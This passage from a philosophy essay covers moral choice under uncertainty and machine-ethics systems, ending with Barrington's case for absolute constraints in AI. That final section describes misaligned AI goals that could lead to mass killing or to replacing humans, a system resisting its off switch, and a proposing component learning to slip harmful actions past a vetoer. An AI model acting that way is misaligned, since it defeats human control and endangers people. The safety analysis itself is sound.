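Some philosophers avoid all these difficulties by denying that the keeper's confidence in moral theories affects what she ought to do. On this view, called *externalism*, she should take account of doubts about the facts, such as whether the hut is empty, but weigh them by the true moral principles, whatever those are. Regardless of her 60% confidence, she ought to open the sluice if utilitarianism is true and keep it shut if the ban is true.

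Brian Weatherson argues that a good person cares about the man and the homeowners, while someone who hedges between theories cares about doing the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, which he considers a kind of fetish. Elizabeth Harman worries that if what a person ought to do depended on her moral beliefs, a sincere believer in a vile theory would be excused from blame. Harman thinks ignorance of basic morality is no excuse. Weatherson also argues that hedging leads to a regress, because the keeper may be unsure whether to follow her favourite theory or maximize expected choiceworthiness, then unsure how to handle that doubt, and so on for ever.

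The regress may be less serious than it looks. Philip Trammell has shown that, on fairly strong assumptions, the different rules for handling doubt converge on the same ranking as we go up the levels. Sepielli says that even if the keeper can't account for all her doubts, accounting for more of them may still be better. Abelard Podgorski gives a further, more technical argument against externalism. He describes cases in which a person's moral and factual beliefs depend on each other, and in which ignoring the moral ones leads her to choose an act certain to be morally worse than another she could have chosen.

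Weatherson's charge of fetishism also seems unfair to the keeper. She can care about the man in the hut and the 200 families and still not know how to weigh his life against their homes. It's hard to see what else she should do, if she cares about them, except consider how likely each answer is to be right. Telling her to follow the true theory doesn't help, because she doesn't know which theory is true, just as Jill doesn't know which drug is the cure.

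## Choosing from what remains

An agent who has screened her options and ranked the rest still has to pick one. If one option ranks above all the others, she should presumably take it. But some options may not be ranked against each other, the best option may require a large sacrifice from her, or the screening may have ruled out every option.

### Best, good enough or unbeaten

Suppose the van's brakes fail on an empty street. The driver can hit a $2,000 stall, hit a $3,000 shed, or scrape the town's war memorial. She would rather wreck the stall than the shed, but she can't say whether damaging the memorial is better or worse than either.

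| Rule | What she may hit |
|---|---|
| Optimizing: take an option at least as good as every other | Nothing qualifies |
| Satisficing: take any option that is good enough (here, one that destroys at most $5,000 of property and harms no monument) | Stall or shed |
| Maximality: take any option that no other option beats | Stall or memorial |

Optimizing and maximality agree whenever the ranking is complete, and philosophers often call both "maximizing". For example, *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006) defines its target as the view that an act is permissible if and only if no alternative has more valuable consequences, which, read literally, is maximality.

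In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Amartya Sen defended maximality for choices that can't wait, because people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging their options. The usual illustration is Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Under maximality, it may eat from either haystack but must not starve, since eating from either is better than starving.

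Maximality can allow a series of choices that ends with a worse option than it began with. Suppose the driver steers towards the stall, switches to the memorial, and then switches to the shed. She never switches to an option she ranks below the one she is leaving, yet she wrecks the shed when she could have wrecked the cheaper stall. To avoid this, she has to remember which options she has already turned down.

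Herbert Simon introduced satisficing as an account of how people choose when they lack the time or knowledge to find the best option. Someone selling a house might take the first offer above $300,000. Taking that offer is a sensible way to get the best result overall if waiting for a better one would cost more than it is likely to bring in. The moral version of satisficing is more controversial because it permits people to do less good than they know they could.

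Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, distinguishes two standards for "good enough". On *absolute-level* satisficing, an outcome must be above some fixed level of goodness. On *comparative* satisficing, it must be reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about. Suppose an aid worker can raise a family's well-being to 55 or to 90 with the same effort. If the fixed level is 50, she may choose 55. If the outcome must be within 10% of the best, she needs at least 81, so she must choose 90.

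Both standards can permit pointless harm. Suppose a ferry is about to carry ten people off a flooding island, and saving nine would be good enough. That standard alone would permit someone to push a passenger overboard. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, formulates several versions of the theory and argues that all permit people to prevent a better outcome in this way. A constraint against killing would protect the passenger, but it wouldn't stop the aid worker from choosing 55 over 90 for no reason.

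### When the best option costs the agent a great deal

Satisficing appeals to people mainly because always doing the best seems too demanding, as when the keeper would have to drown to save other people's houses. But a fixed standard for what is good enough can be just as demanding, since in a disaster an agent might have to give up both arms just to meet it.

According to Slater's *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, Richard Yetter Chappell therefore limits how much willpower a situation can require of the agent, but she must do as much good as she can with the effort she makes. This rules out choosing 55 over 90. Slater still rejects the view. One worry is that a violent man might need enormous willpower not to hit his neighbour, but hitting him would still be impermissible.

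A more promising approach lets the agent choose an option if every alternative that does more good would require enough extra sacrifice from her to excuse her from taking it. Scheffler's theory, which lets her give her own well-being ten times the usual weight, is one way to set how much is enough. This permission applies more readily to refusing to help than to doing harm. For example, a driver may refuse to rescue a stranger if she would lose her arms doing so, but she is not permitted to run over a pedestrian to save her arms.

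Joe Horton found a problem with such permissions, which *All or nothing but if not all next best or nothing* tries to solve. Suppose two children are about to die. You can do nothing, or you can save one or both of them and lose your arms. It seems permissible to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great. But it seems wrong to save only one, because you could save the other as well with no further sacrifice. Horton argues that if both claims are true, someone who isn't going to save both children ought to save neither. That is hard to believe, since one more child would die as a result.

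Theron Pummer's solution is that saving only one child can be *conditionally* permissible, meaning permissible given that you aren't going to save both. You still ought to save both or neither. This seems right, because it implies that someone who saves one child and leaves the other to die acts wrongly, but not that he should leave both to die instead.

Horton's case also violates *expansion consistency*, the principle that if two options are both permissible, adding more options must leave both permissible or make both impermissible. When you can save only one child, you may do so or do nothing. Once you can save both, saving only one becomes wrong, but doing nothing remains permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expansion consistency and contraction consistency together give expected utility theory its maximizing character, which leaves little room for *supererogatory*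 acts, meaning acts better than morality requires. So anyone who believes in such acts has a reason to doubt at least one of these principles.

Barrington calls any option that passes his filter permissible and the best of them supererogatory, meaning good but not required. Without some further limit this is too permissive, because an agent could reject a better option even when taking it would require no sacrifice from her.

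### A screen that depends on the other options

Instead of using a fixed risk threshold, an agent could compare each option with the safest one available. Suppose a doctor is choosing an operation for a patient's painful knee. She rules out any operation with more than ten times the risk of death of the safest, then picks the one that helps most from the rest. Operation S kills 1 patient in 100,000 and helps least. Operation A kills 10 in 100,000 and helps more. Operation B kills 50 in 100,000 and helps most. She rules out B and picks A.

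| Available operations | Highest risk allowed | Operations that pass | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 in 10,000 | A and B | B |
| A, B and S | 1 in 10,000 | A and S | A |

Adding S makes her switch from B to A, though she never chooses S. This breaks contraction consistency, because she may choose A from all three operations but not from A and B alone.

Her choice now depends on the order in which she works. If she first crosses out S because it helps so little, she performs B. If she applies the screen to all three, she performs A. A company that sells the equipment for both B and S could exploit this to get more doctors to perform B by withdrawing S from the market.

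Breaking the principle isn't always a mistake, although it often looks like one. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives the example of a man who chooses apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies when he hears that there is also chocolate mousse. We might doubt that he was being rational. In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who makes a similar switch for a sensible reason. He orders salmon in an unfamiliar restaurant because he doesn't trust it to cook a steak, then switches to steak when he learns that it also serves snails and frogs' legs. He doesn't want either, but he takes them as a sign that the chef is good.

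In one of Sen's examples, a polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. If there is also a large slice, she takes the medium one. Critics reply that this description leaves out her wish not to be greedy. Taking the medium slice is greedy only when it is the largest. They therefore count taking it when there is a larger slice as a different option, and don't consider her choices inconsistent.

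This reply is fair to the guest, but if any change to the list could turn an old option into a new one, nobody could ever break the principle. We have to decide which changes matter, and Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that to do this we need to know about the chooser's aims, values or norms as well as their choices.

So a moral agent shouldn't have to satisfy contraction consistency when the extra option gives her new information or changes what her act amounts to. The doctor learns nothing new about A or B from S, and she isn't going to perform S. She might say that performing B becomes reckless once something fifty times safer is available. That objection has some merit, and American courts often ask whether a manufacturer could have used a safer design. But B still helps more than A and still kills four more patients in every 10,000. If the extra benefit was worth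 that risk without S, it's hard to see why adding S would change that.

Relative screens also give bad results when the safest option is very safe. If its risk is 1 in 10 billion, the screen rules out an option with a risk of 1 in 500 million, which nobody would worry about. If its risk is zero, the screen rules out every option that carries any risk. In the van case, where Left endangers nobody, the screen would rule out Right however small *p* was.

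A fixed threshold avoids these problems. If the doctor rules out any operation that kills more than 1 patient in 1,000, all three pass, and she performs B whether or not S is available. More generally, whether an option passes a fixed threshold doesn't depend on the other options, so the best of those that pass is still the best of them when others are removed.

The relative screen does have one advantage over a fixed threshold, which can rule out every option. The safest option always passes the relative screen, so the agent always has something to choose.

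### When the screen rules out everything

Suppose a car's brakes fail on a crowded street, and the driver follows a rule that excludes any option that would cause more than 0.0001 deaths on average.

| Option | What may happen | Average number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | Certainly kills one pedestrian | 1 |
| Left | Has a 1 in 10 chance of killing a cyclist | 0.1 |
| Right | Has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 20 people at a bus stop | 0.2 |

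Every option fails, so she seems to do wrong whatever she does. Philosophers call this a *prohibition dilemma*, as distinct from an *obligation dilemma*, in which an agent ought to do each of two things but can't do both. The best-known prohibition dilemma comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* recounts, a guard at a Nazi camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will be killed. If she refuses, he will have both killed.

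Kant, John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that a good moral theory doesn't allow real dilemmas. One argument against them uses two principles that many people accept:

1. If an agent ought to do A and ought to do B, she ought to do both.
2. If she ought to do something, she can do it.

In a dilemma, an agent ought to do A and ought to do B, but can't do both. Two principles together rule this out. The first is that if she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both. The second is that if she ought to do something, she can do it. So either there are no dilemmas or one of the principles is false. Bernard Williams rejected the first principle, and others have rejected the second.

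Those who deny that moral dilemmas exist can say that Sophie's real duty is to save one child or the other, because that is the best she can do. We think this way about a person who can rescue only one of two swimmers. It's less natural to say that Sophie has a duty to pick a child to be killed. Peter Vallentyne has argued that plausible principles about obligation may rule out obligation dilemmas while leaving prohibition dilemmas possible.

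Some philosophers, such as Alan Donagan, think moral dilemmas arise only when people have created them by doing wrong. A driver who ignored a warning light for weeks might face one. Thomas Hill replies that morality should still guide what she does from then on, however she got there.

The driver can choose without settling this debate, because even if every option is wrong, some may be worse than others. Barrington mentions several ways to rank the options that his filter removes, such as by how badly they violate the agent's duties or by their overall expected value.

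If she tries to minimize the gravest violation, she has to decide how to measure a violation's severity. Right has the lowest chance of killing anyone, but it could kill the most people. Left causes the fewest deaths on average, and no other option has a milder worst case, so it is the most defensible choice here.

She could instead *relax the screen by steps*, for example by repeatedly raising the limit tenfold until an action passes. When the limit reaches 0.1, Left passes and Right doesn't, so she turns Left. This can give a different result from minimizing deaths. Suppose she could also steer into a gallery, which would cause 0.09 deaths on average and destroy paintings worth $5 million. Minimizing deaths would require her to hit the gallery. With the limit at 0.1, the gallery and Left both pass, so she can weigh deaths against property. At $10 million a death, the gallery's lower risk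 is worth only $100,000, much less than the paintings, so she turns Left.

Relaxing the screen therefore keeps some of the weighing the agent would do in an ordinary case. The size of the steps is arbitrary, though, and very small steps would bring her back to minimizing. She should also fix the steps in advance, because if she set the new limit at, say, twice the lowest risk available, adding an option could change her choice, just as S changed the doctor's.

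A third proposal is to do nothing when every option is ruled out. This suits someone who can't tell which option is safest and loses little by waiting, such as a surgeon with a stable patient and an uncertain diagnosis. Someone who accepts a constraint against killing also has a reason to favour inaction, since letting a person die doesn't usually violate that constraint.

Doing nothing also has outcomes. If the driver holds the wheel still, she goes Straight and certainly kills the pedestrian, and if Sophie refuses to choose, both children die. An agent should therefore list inaction as an option and predict its outcomes like those of any other. Whoever makes inaction the default should have reason to expect that it usually does less harm than acting in the situations the rule covers.

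### What the agent may owe afterwards

Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus used people's feelings to argue that dilemmas are real. Sophie will feel terrible guilt whichever child she saves, and we would think less of her if she felt none. If guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, as the argument assumes, then she does wrong either way.

One reply is that regret, rather than guilt, may be the appropriate feeling. In an example by Edmund Santurri, an army medic has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. She will deeply regret the pain she caused, but she has no reason to believe she did wrong. Anyone who insists that Sophie should feel guilt is assuming that she did wrong, which the argument was supposed to prove.

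People can also understandably feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong. The encyclopedia describes Bill, who is driving carefully when a boy he couldn't have seen coming sleds in front of his car and is killed. It would still be disturbing if Bill calmly said that he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the boy's parents no apology.

An agent may owe something to the people she harmed even if she chose correctly, just as the hiker owed the cabin's owner for the food and furniture. Ross thought someone who breaks a minor promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the person she made it to. If the driver turns Left and hits the cyclist, she should stop and help him, and explain to him or his family what happened. Someone should also pay for his care, though it needn't be the driver if the company failed to service the van. In that case the company has done wrong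 even if the driver hasn't, and it ought to check the brakes on its other vans before anyone drives them again.

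## Machines that screen and rank their actions

Someone who programs a machine to choose between actions has to specify in advance how it predicts outcomes, grades them, and uses the grades, whereas a human driver can leave her values vague until an emergency forces her to choose. Researchers in *machine ethics*, the study of how computers can reason about right and wrong, have built small systems that carry out these steps. Because the rules are explicit, we can work out what each system would do in a case its designers never discussed.

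### A robot that predicts before it moves

In 2014, Alan Winfield and two colleagues gave a robot a *consequence engine*, a component that simulates every available action before the robot acts. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes the experiment. The robot is heading for a target while a human walks towards a hole. Normally the robot must avoid collisions, but if the simulation shows the human falling in, it is allowed to block the human's path.

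The engine scores each action's outcome for the human and for the robot, giving 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine keeps all the safe actions. Otherwise it keeps only those with the least bad outcome for the human. For example, if carrying on would score 10 for the human and blocking the way would score 4, the robot blocks the way.

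Small wheeled robots played both the rescuer and the humans. The "humans" steered around obstacles, so the rescuer could divert them by approaching. With one human in danger, it succeeded every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs (both in 9%) and neither in about 42%. The results depended partly on which human moved first and whether the rescuer had time to reach both.

The robot used weights instead of the screening rule described above. For each action it added up scores for progress towards the target, danger to itself, danger to the humans and closeness to them, and took the action with the highest total. Winfield's team chose weights that made it behave as if some actions were vetoed. An observer could not have told from its behaviour that it was weighing actions rather than screening them, as with the agent who counts each of her killings as 1,000 deaths.

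### What a proof can establish

Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine as a strict filter. Its designer ranks the kinds of actor by priority, such as humans before robots. For the first kind, the engine adds up the scores under each action and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It then repeats this for the next kind, and the robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its target.

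Humans therefore have lexical priority over robots, but the engine adds up harms to different humans. One person in a collision scores 4 and one person in the hole scores 10, so two people in collisions (8) rank as better than one person in the hole, and three (12) rank as worse. Choosing these numbers meant taking a position, perhaps unintentionally, on whether several smaller harms can outweigh one larger harm.

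The researchers then used *model checking*, in which a program examines every possible run of a system. This required a simpler world, a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square, and at each step each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The researchers proved that the robot always reached its target, and that neither human fell in if the robot knew of the danger and had a safe path to that person. They couldn't prove that no human ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. One human never fell in, but the other did with a probability of about 72%, because the robot first moved to a far corner.

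They also tested the engine by itself. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. The engine never selected an action that would put a human in the hole unless all four actions would.

That is a strong guarantee about how the engine chooses, but it assumes the predictions are correct. If the simulation is wrong, the engine can still choose the wrong action. It also evaluates only one action ahead, so it may pick an action that leaves it with only bad options. And the priority list doesn't allow a robot to pass slightly too close to someone, even to avoid its own destruction.

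### Setting the weights

A later robot used a consequence engine to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect humans first, obey orders second and preserve itself third. According to Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, its designers gave any predicted breach a large negative value, with the largest for breaches of the first law. Every few seconds the engine checked the robot's plans and replaced any that would lead to a breach. Nallur considers this design extremely fragile because a typing error in one of the values could reverse the robot's priorities.

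Programmers could instead have a machine estimate the weights from examples. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, start with cases in which people already know the right answer. Their program searches for weights that reproduce those answers, then applies the weights to new cases. In their example, a man has promised his mother that he will eat a piece of cake himself, but his hungry niece wants it. His promise is a reason to eat the cake, with a weight of 2, and her hunger is a reason to give it to her, with a weight of 3.

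All the weights are finite, so the model can't represent an absolute ban as an infinitely heavy reason. But it includes *undercutters*, facts that reduce a reason's weight to zero. If the fact that an action is a killing undercut every reason for it, no benefit could justify it. Such a ban would resemble McDowell's silencing more than outweighing. The method needs cases with agreed answers, but people disagree most about cases in which severe harm would do a great deal of good.

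### Where an aircraft should land

An uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing faces a choice much like the van driver's. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, return to a system they had built with two colleagues, which follows four principles: do not harm people (f₁), do not harm animals (f₂), do not damage the aircraft itself (f₃) and do not damage property (f₄). The aircraft chooses the plan that breaks the fewest and least serious principles. Their order is

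f₄ > f₃ > f₂ > f₁

Dennis and Fisher define the sign so that breaking the principle on the left is less unethical than breaking the one on the right. Harming people is therefore the worst violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. The order is easy to misread as meaning that property matters most, and an aircraft programmed that way would land on people to avoid power lines.

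| Landing site | Principle at risk |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Property |
| Field with overhead power lines | Property |
| Field with people in it | People |

If all four sites are within reach, the aircraft lands in the empty field. If that field is out of reach, it can use the road or the field with power lines, which rank equally because both put only property at risk. It lands among people only if it has no other site. Dennis and Fisher used model checking to confirm that it behaved as intended for every combination of sites.

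Nallur objects that this kind of verification assumes a single foreseen context and a single possible plan. The objection about plans seems mistaken, since the check covered combinations of several plans, but the objection about context is fair. The aircraft records only whether a site puts a principle at risk, not how probable or severe the damage is. It treats a power line as property even if a hospital depends on it. It would also choose a site where it would wreck a stranger's house over one where it would only dent its own wing, which is hard to defend.

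### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher use the example of a smart home that controls its own lights to dispute some engineers' view that the only check needed is for the people affected by a system to approve its values. In the example, the house is on fire and it is dark. The designers wanted the house to turn on the lights so that people could see, and then tell everyone to leave. They gave people's safety a value of 10 and the lights being on a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

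The house followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using an evil as a means to a good. Turning on the lights and evacuating people had a total value of 9. But having the lights on was a negative consequence, and people could leave only because the lights were on. The house therefore ruled out the evacuation because it used a bad means to a good end.

The designers and their colleagues couldn't at first agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate side effect of the lights being on. The lights themselves would then be harmless, and the evacuation could go ahead. This works, but it changes the description of the outcome, not the moral rule. The rule sets no minimum size for an evil, so a value of −1 blocked the evacuation just as a death would have. A human follower of the doctrine would never think of an electricity bill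 as an evil, but the machine counts it as one because a programmer gave it a negative value.

### A planner with several moral theories

The aircraft and the house follow one theory and treat their predictions as certain. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that can handle uncertain outcomes and several theories at once. The planner builds on Sven Ove Hansson's *hypothetical retrospection*, in which an agent imagines each way her choice might turn out and asks whether she could still defend it, given what she knew when she made it.

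Suppose a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If the drug fails, the company can still defend its choice, because the chance was worth taking. If it makes the beauty product, it will have to admit that it passed up a good chance to save lives.

The planner treats each possible outcome of a plan as an argument for that plan. An outcome of a rival plan defeats the argument if, according to one of the theories, that outcome is better and the rival plan also had better prospects from the start. A plan's *non-acceptability* is the total probability of its defeated outcomes, counted separately for each theory. The planner picks the plan with the lowest non-acceptability.

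In the main example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and may die before his next delivery arrives in two hours. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to take it. The planner considers two theories of equal rank, a utilitarian one and an absolute ban on stealing.

| Plan | What may happen | Average number of deaths | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal dies (84%) or lives (16%) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
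| Steal the insulin | Both live (60%), only Hal dies (15%), only Carla dies (15%) or both die (10%) | 0.5 | 1 |

The utilitarian theory objects to waiting whenever Hal dies, which has a probability of 0.84. The ban objects to stealing in every case, even when everyone lives. So the planner tells Hal to wait, although stealing would cause fewer deaths on average. (The paper's formula, read literally, counts every defeating argument separately. That would raise the figure for stealing to 3, with the same result.)

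The planner accounts for how probable an objection is but not for how serious it is, so an objection to a theft counts as much as an objection to a death. Even if waiting were certain to kill Hal, the two plans would only tie.

In a larger experiment, each step lasts ten minutes, the delivery is 200 minutes away, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying at each step without insulin. One theory counts only Hal's well-being, another counts only Carla's, and the third is the ban. With all three ranked equally, the planner now selects stealing. The ban raises the non-acceptability of stealing from 0.109 to 0.237. The increase of 0.128 is exactly the chance that Hal survives two steps without being caught (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8). The ban therefore seems to count against stealing only when Hal lives long enough to take the insulin. An "absolute" ban ranked equally with other theories is one objection among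 several, and it matters less when the agent is likely to fail.

Ranking the theories in strict order causes the usual problem with lexical priority under risk. If Carla's well-being comes first, Hal has to stay at home because he may not expose her to any risk, whereas if Hal's comes first, any chance of saving him justifies endangering her. The calculations took less than a tenth of a second, but Kolker and colleagues expect the time to grow exponentially with the size of the problem. They recommend the planner only for small problems that need careful moral scrutiny.

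### Testing agents that learn

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more, without being given a complete decision procedure. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 small trolley problems for testing what such agents learn. An agent moves around a grid, where it can pull levers and push people, and earns its reward by reaching a goal.

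Each test comes with a *morality chain*, a list of norms in strict order. An agent gets a score from 0 to 1 on each norm, and the overall score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. The weight of each higher norm is

(sum of all lower weights + 1) ÷ β

where β is the smallest difference in scores that counts as significant. With two norms and β = 0.01, the higher norm has a weight of (1 + 1) ÷ 0.01 = 200.

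In one problem, a trolley will kill five people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley so that it kills three others, or push one person in front of it, which kills that person and saves the five. The norms are to avoid harming anyone by pushing them and to minimise deaths. The formula gives these overall scores:

| Action | Deaths | Avoiding pushes comes first | Minimising deaths comes first |
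|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push one person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

When avoiding pushes ranks first, an agent that lets five people die scores 0.995, and saving two of them adds only 0.002. An agent may therefore score nearly perfectly while allowing avoidable deaths. The order also isn't strictly lexical, because the weights are finite. A perfect score on the lower norm can make up for a chance of pushing someone if that chance is below 1 in 200, which acts as something like a risk threshold.

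Rosen and colleagues trained four kinds of agent and compared them with one that acted at random. They report average scores for 14 combinations of chains and problems.

| Agent | Training | Range of scores | Worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward for the task only | 0.019–0.520 | 12 of 14 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Task reward, with an adjustable penalty for exceeding a limit on moral cost | 0.019–0.764 | 13 of 14 |
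| CPO | Task reward, with a limit on moral cost built into each update | 0.470–0.906 | 2 of 14 |
| PPO Shaped | Task reward minus moral cost | 0.786–0.996 | None |
| Random | None | 0.051–0.955 | – |

The best agent learned from a single score, its reward reduced by moral costs. Two other agents had explicit limits on moral cost, and one of them did worse than chance almost everywhere. So setting a limit doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to stay within it.

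The comparison with random behaviour also shows that an agent can score highly by acting at random. Rosen and colleagues single out a problem on which the best agent scored 0.996 and the one trained only on the task scored 0.192. The random agent scored 0.955 on the same problem. That problem's chain puts avoiding direct harm near the top, and an agent that moves at random probably seldom pushes anyone onto the track.

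Another weakness of the training signal is that it penalizes an agent only once per run for breaking a norm such as "do not push". After the first push, more pushes bring no further penalty under that norm, although any deaths may still count under another. A threshold deontologist has a similar problem once the threshold is passed.

### A hard rule that comes before life

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) want developers to use explicit moral rules both throughout an AI system's training and when it acts. They provide a short program that compares actions using a table of properties. Protecting life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, respecting autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. The program finds the highest priority at which two actions differ and picks the action with fewer violations at that priority.

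Suppose an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth would endanger a life, while lying breaks only the rule of truthfulness, so the program selects the lie without needing a special exception for lying to murderers. It still records the lie as a violation, much as Thomson would say that the hiker who breaks into a cabin infringes the owner's right.

Drechsler and Plump give non-discrimination a priority of 80 in their code, but they also mark it as *hard*. In their example, the program sensibly rejects a discriminatory act that would avoid a minor inconvenience. The result is more troubling when a life is at stake.

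Imagine a hospital program that has to assign a nurse to a patient who attacks men and has nearly killed two of them. Choosing a woman because of her sex would violate the rule against discrimination. Following the rota would send a man and endanger his life. The program compares the two actions as follows:

1. It checks whether each action breaks a hard rule. Choosing a woman does, and following the rota doesn't.
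2. Since only one action breaks a hard rule, it immediately picks the other one.
3. It never compares the priorities, so the 100 for protecting life has no effect.

The program therefore sends the man. It is working as designed, because Drechsler and Plump state that hard rules come before all the others. But a hospital manager who saw 100 next to life and 80 next to non-discrimination would expect the opposite.

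Making the protection of life a hard rule too would reverse the result. Both actions would then break a hard rule, so the program would compare priorities and select the action that protects life, which has priority level 100. With this table, the change would affect only conflicts between life and non-discrimination, because life already takes precedence over everything else. Someone who believes that discrimination is never permissible might reject the change, but she should know that she is choosing between the two rules.

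The program also records each violation as yes or no. According to the table, an action violates the protection of life if it creates "substantial danger", so whoever fills in the answers has to decide how much danger is substantial. In the van case, the program would pick Left if the risk of killing someone behind the stall counted as substantial. If it didn't, the program would report a tie between wrecking a $40,000 car and wrecking a $2,000 stall, because it has no rules about property. Drechsler and Plump think a system should report such ties openly, and might then ask a person or apply a secondary goal such as cost.

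### Absolute constraints as a safety measure

A developer may want absolute constraints in an AI system even if she doesn't believe in them as moral principles. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues for them as protection against systems whose goals turn out to differ from ours. If an advanced system sets out to kill millions of people, it may be right that this would be for the best, but its goals are far more likely to be wrong.

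Suppose we think there is a 1 in 100 chance that a system will develop goals that lead it to attempt mass murder, and a 1 in 10 million chance that it will do so because mass murder is what we should want. If it makes the attempt, the first explanation is 100,000 times as likely as the second. Hare's argument for fixed rules has the same form.

Barrington sees a second danger in a system that understands its goal perfectly. The resources that make a hundred humans happy might one day support a million artificial beings who are each ten times happier. A system that maximised well-being would then have a reason to replace us. Its developers could try to make it believe that humans are worth more, but that false belief might lead to others. The system might conclude, for example, that human DNA is what matters, and fill the world with creatures that have our DNA and no feelings. A duty not to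 kill us doesn't require the system to believe anything false about value.

He also expects constraints to make learning safer, because a system that learns by trial and error shouldn't try a catastrophic action even once. They might help people keep control too, since a system whose goals favor staying on could still have a duty not to interfere with its off switch.

To deal with risk, Barrington proposes a variant of his filter. The system works out how badly each option is expected to violate its duties, rounds the result to the nearest multiple of some number *n*, and uses expected value to break ties. If a killing counts as −10 million and *n* is 2,000, a 1 in 100,000 risk of killing someone scores −100, which rounds to zero. A 1 in 1,000 risk scores −10,000, which rounding leaves unchanged. With these figures, the variant gives the same verdicts in the van case as the original filter.

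Unlike the filter, rounding always leaves an option to choose. Barrington adds that if every option is dangerous, a large benefit can still justify a tiny extra risk, because the two risks will usually round to the same number. But with these figures, two risks can round to the same number only if they differ by less than about 1 in 5,000. Between a 10% and a 10.1% risk of killing someone, the system would have to choose the first, however much more good the second would do. Barrington lets *n* vary with the context, so he could round more coarsely when all the options are bad, but he would then need a rule for choosing *n*.

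Critics of absolutist AI object that a system that doesn't maximise expected value will act irrationally and get worse outcomes than it could have. Barrington replies that accepting worse outcomes is the point of a constraint. Critics also argue that a sufficiently advanced system would learn to discard its constraints because they reduce its reward. Barrington answers that this depends on how developers train it. If they penalised the system for taking an unacceptable risk even when no harm resulted, breaking the constraint would never increase its reward. For example, they could penalise it for prescribing a headache pill that had a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if the patient recovered.

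Developers could also train two components separately, a *maximizer* that proposes actions and a *vetoer* that blocks those with too high a risk of violating a duty. The maximizer would learn not to propose actions that the vetoer will block, but it would also have an incentive to find harmful actions that the vetoer fails to detect. Barrington accepts that a constraint must be worded well enough to leave no such loopholes, and mentions a system that is forbidden to kill people but makes their lives so miserable that they kill themselves.

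His argument is therefore strongest for acts that are easy to recognise and that we will almost certainly never want, such as killing millions of people. It gives little support to an absolute ban on every act that might injure someone, which would rule out driving.
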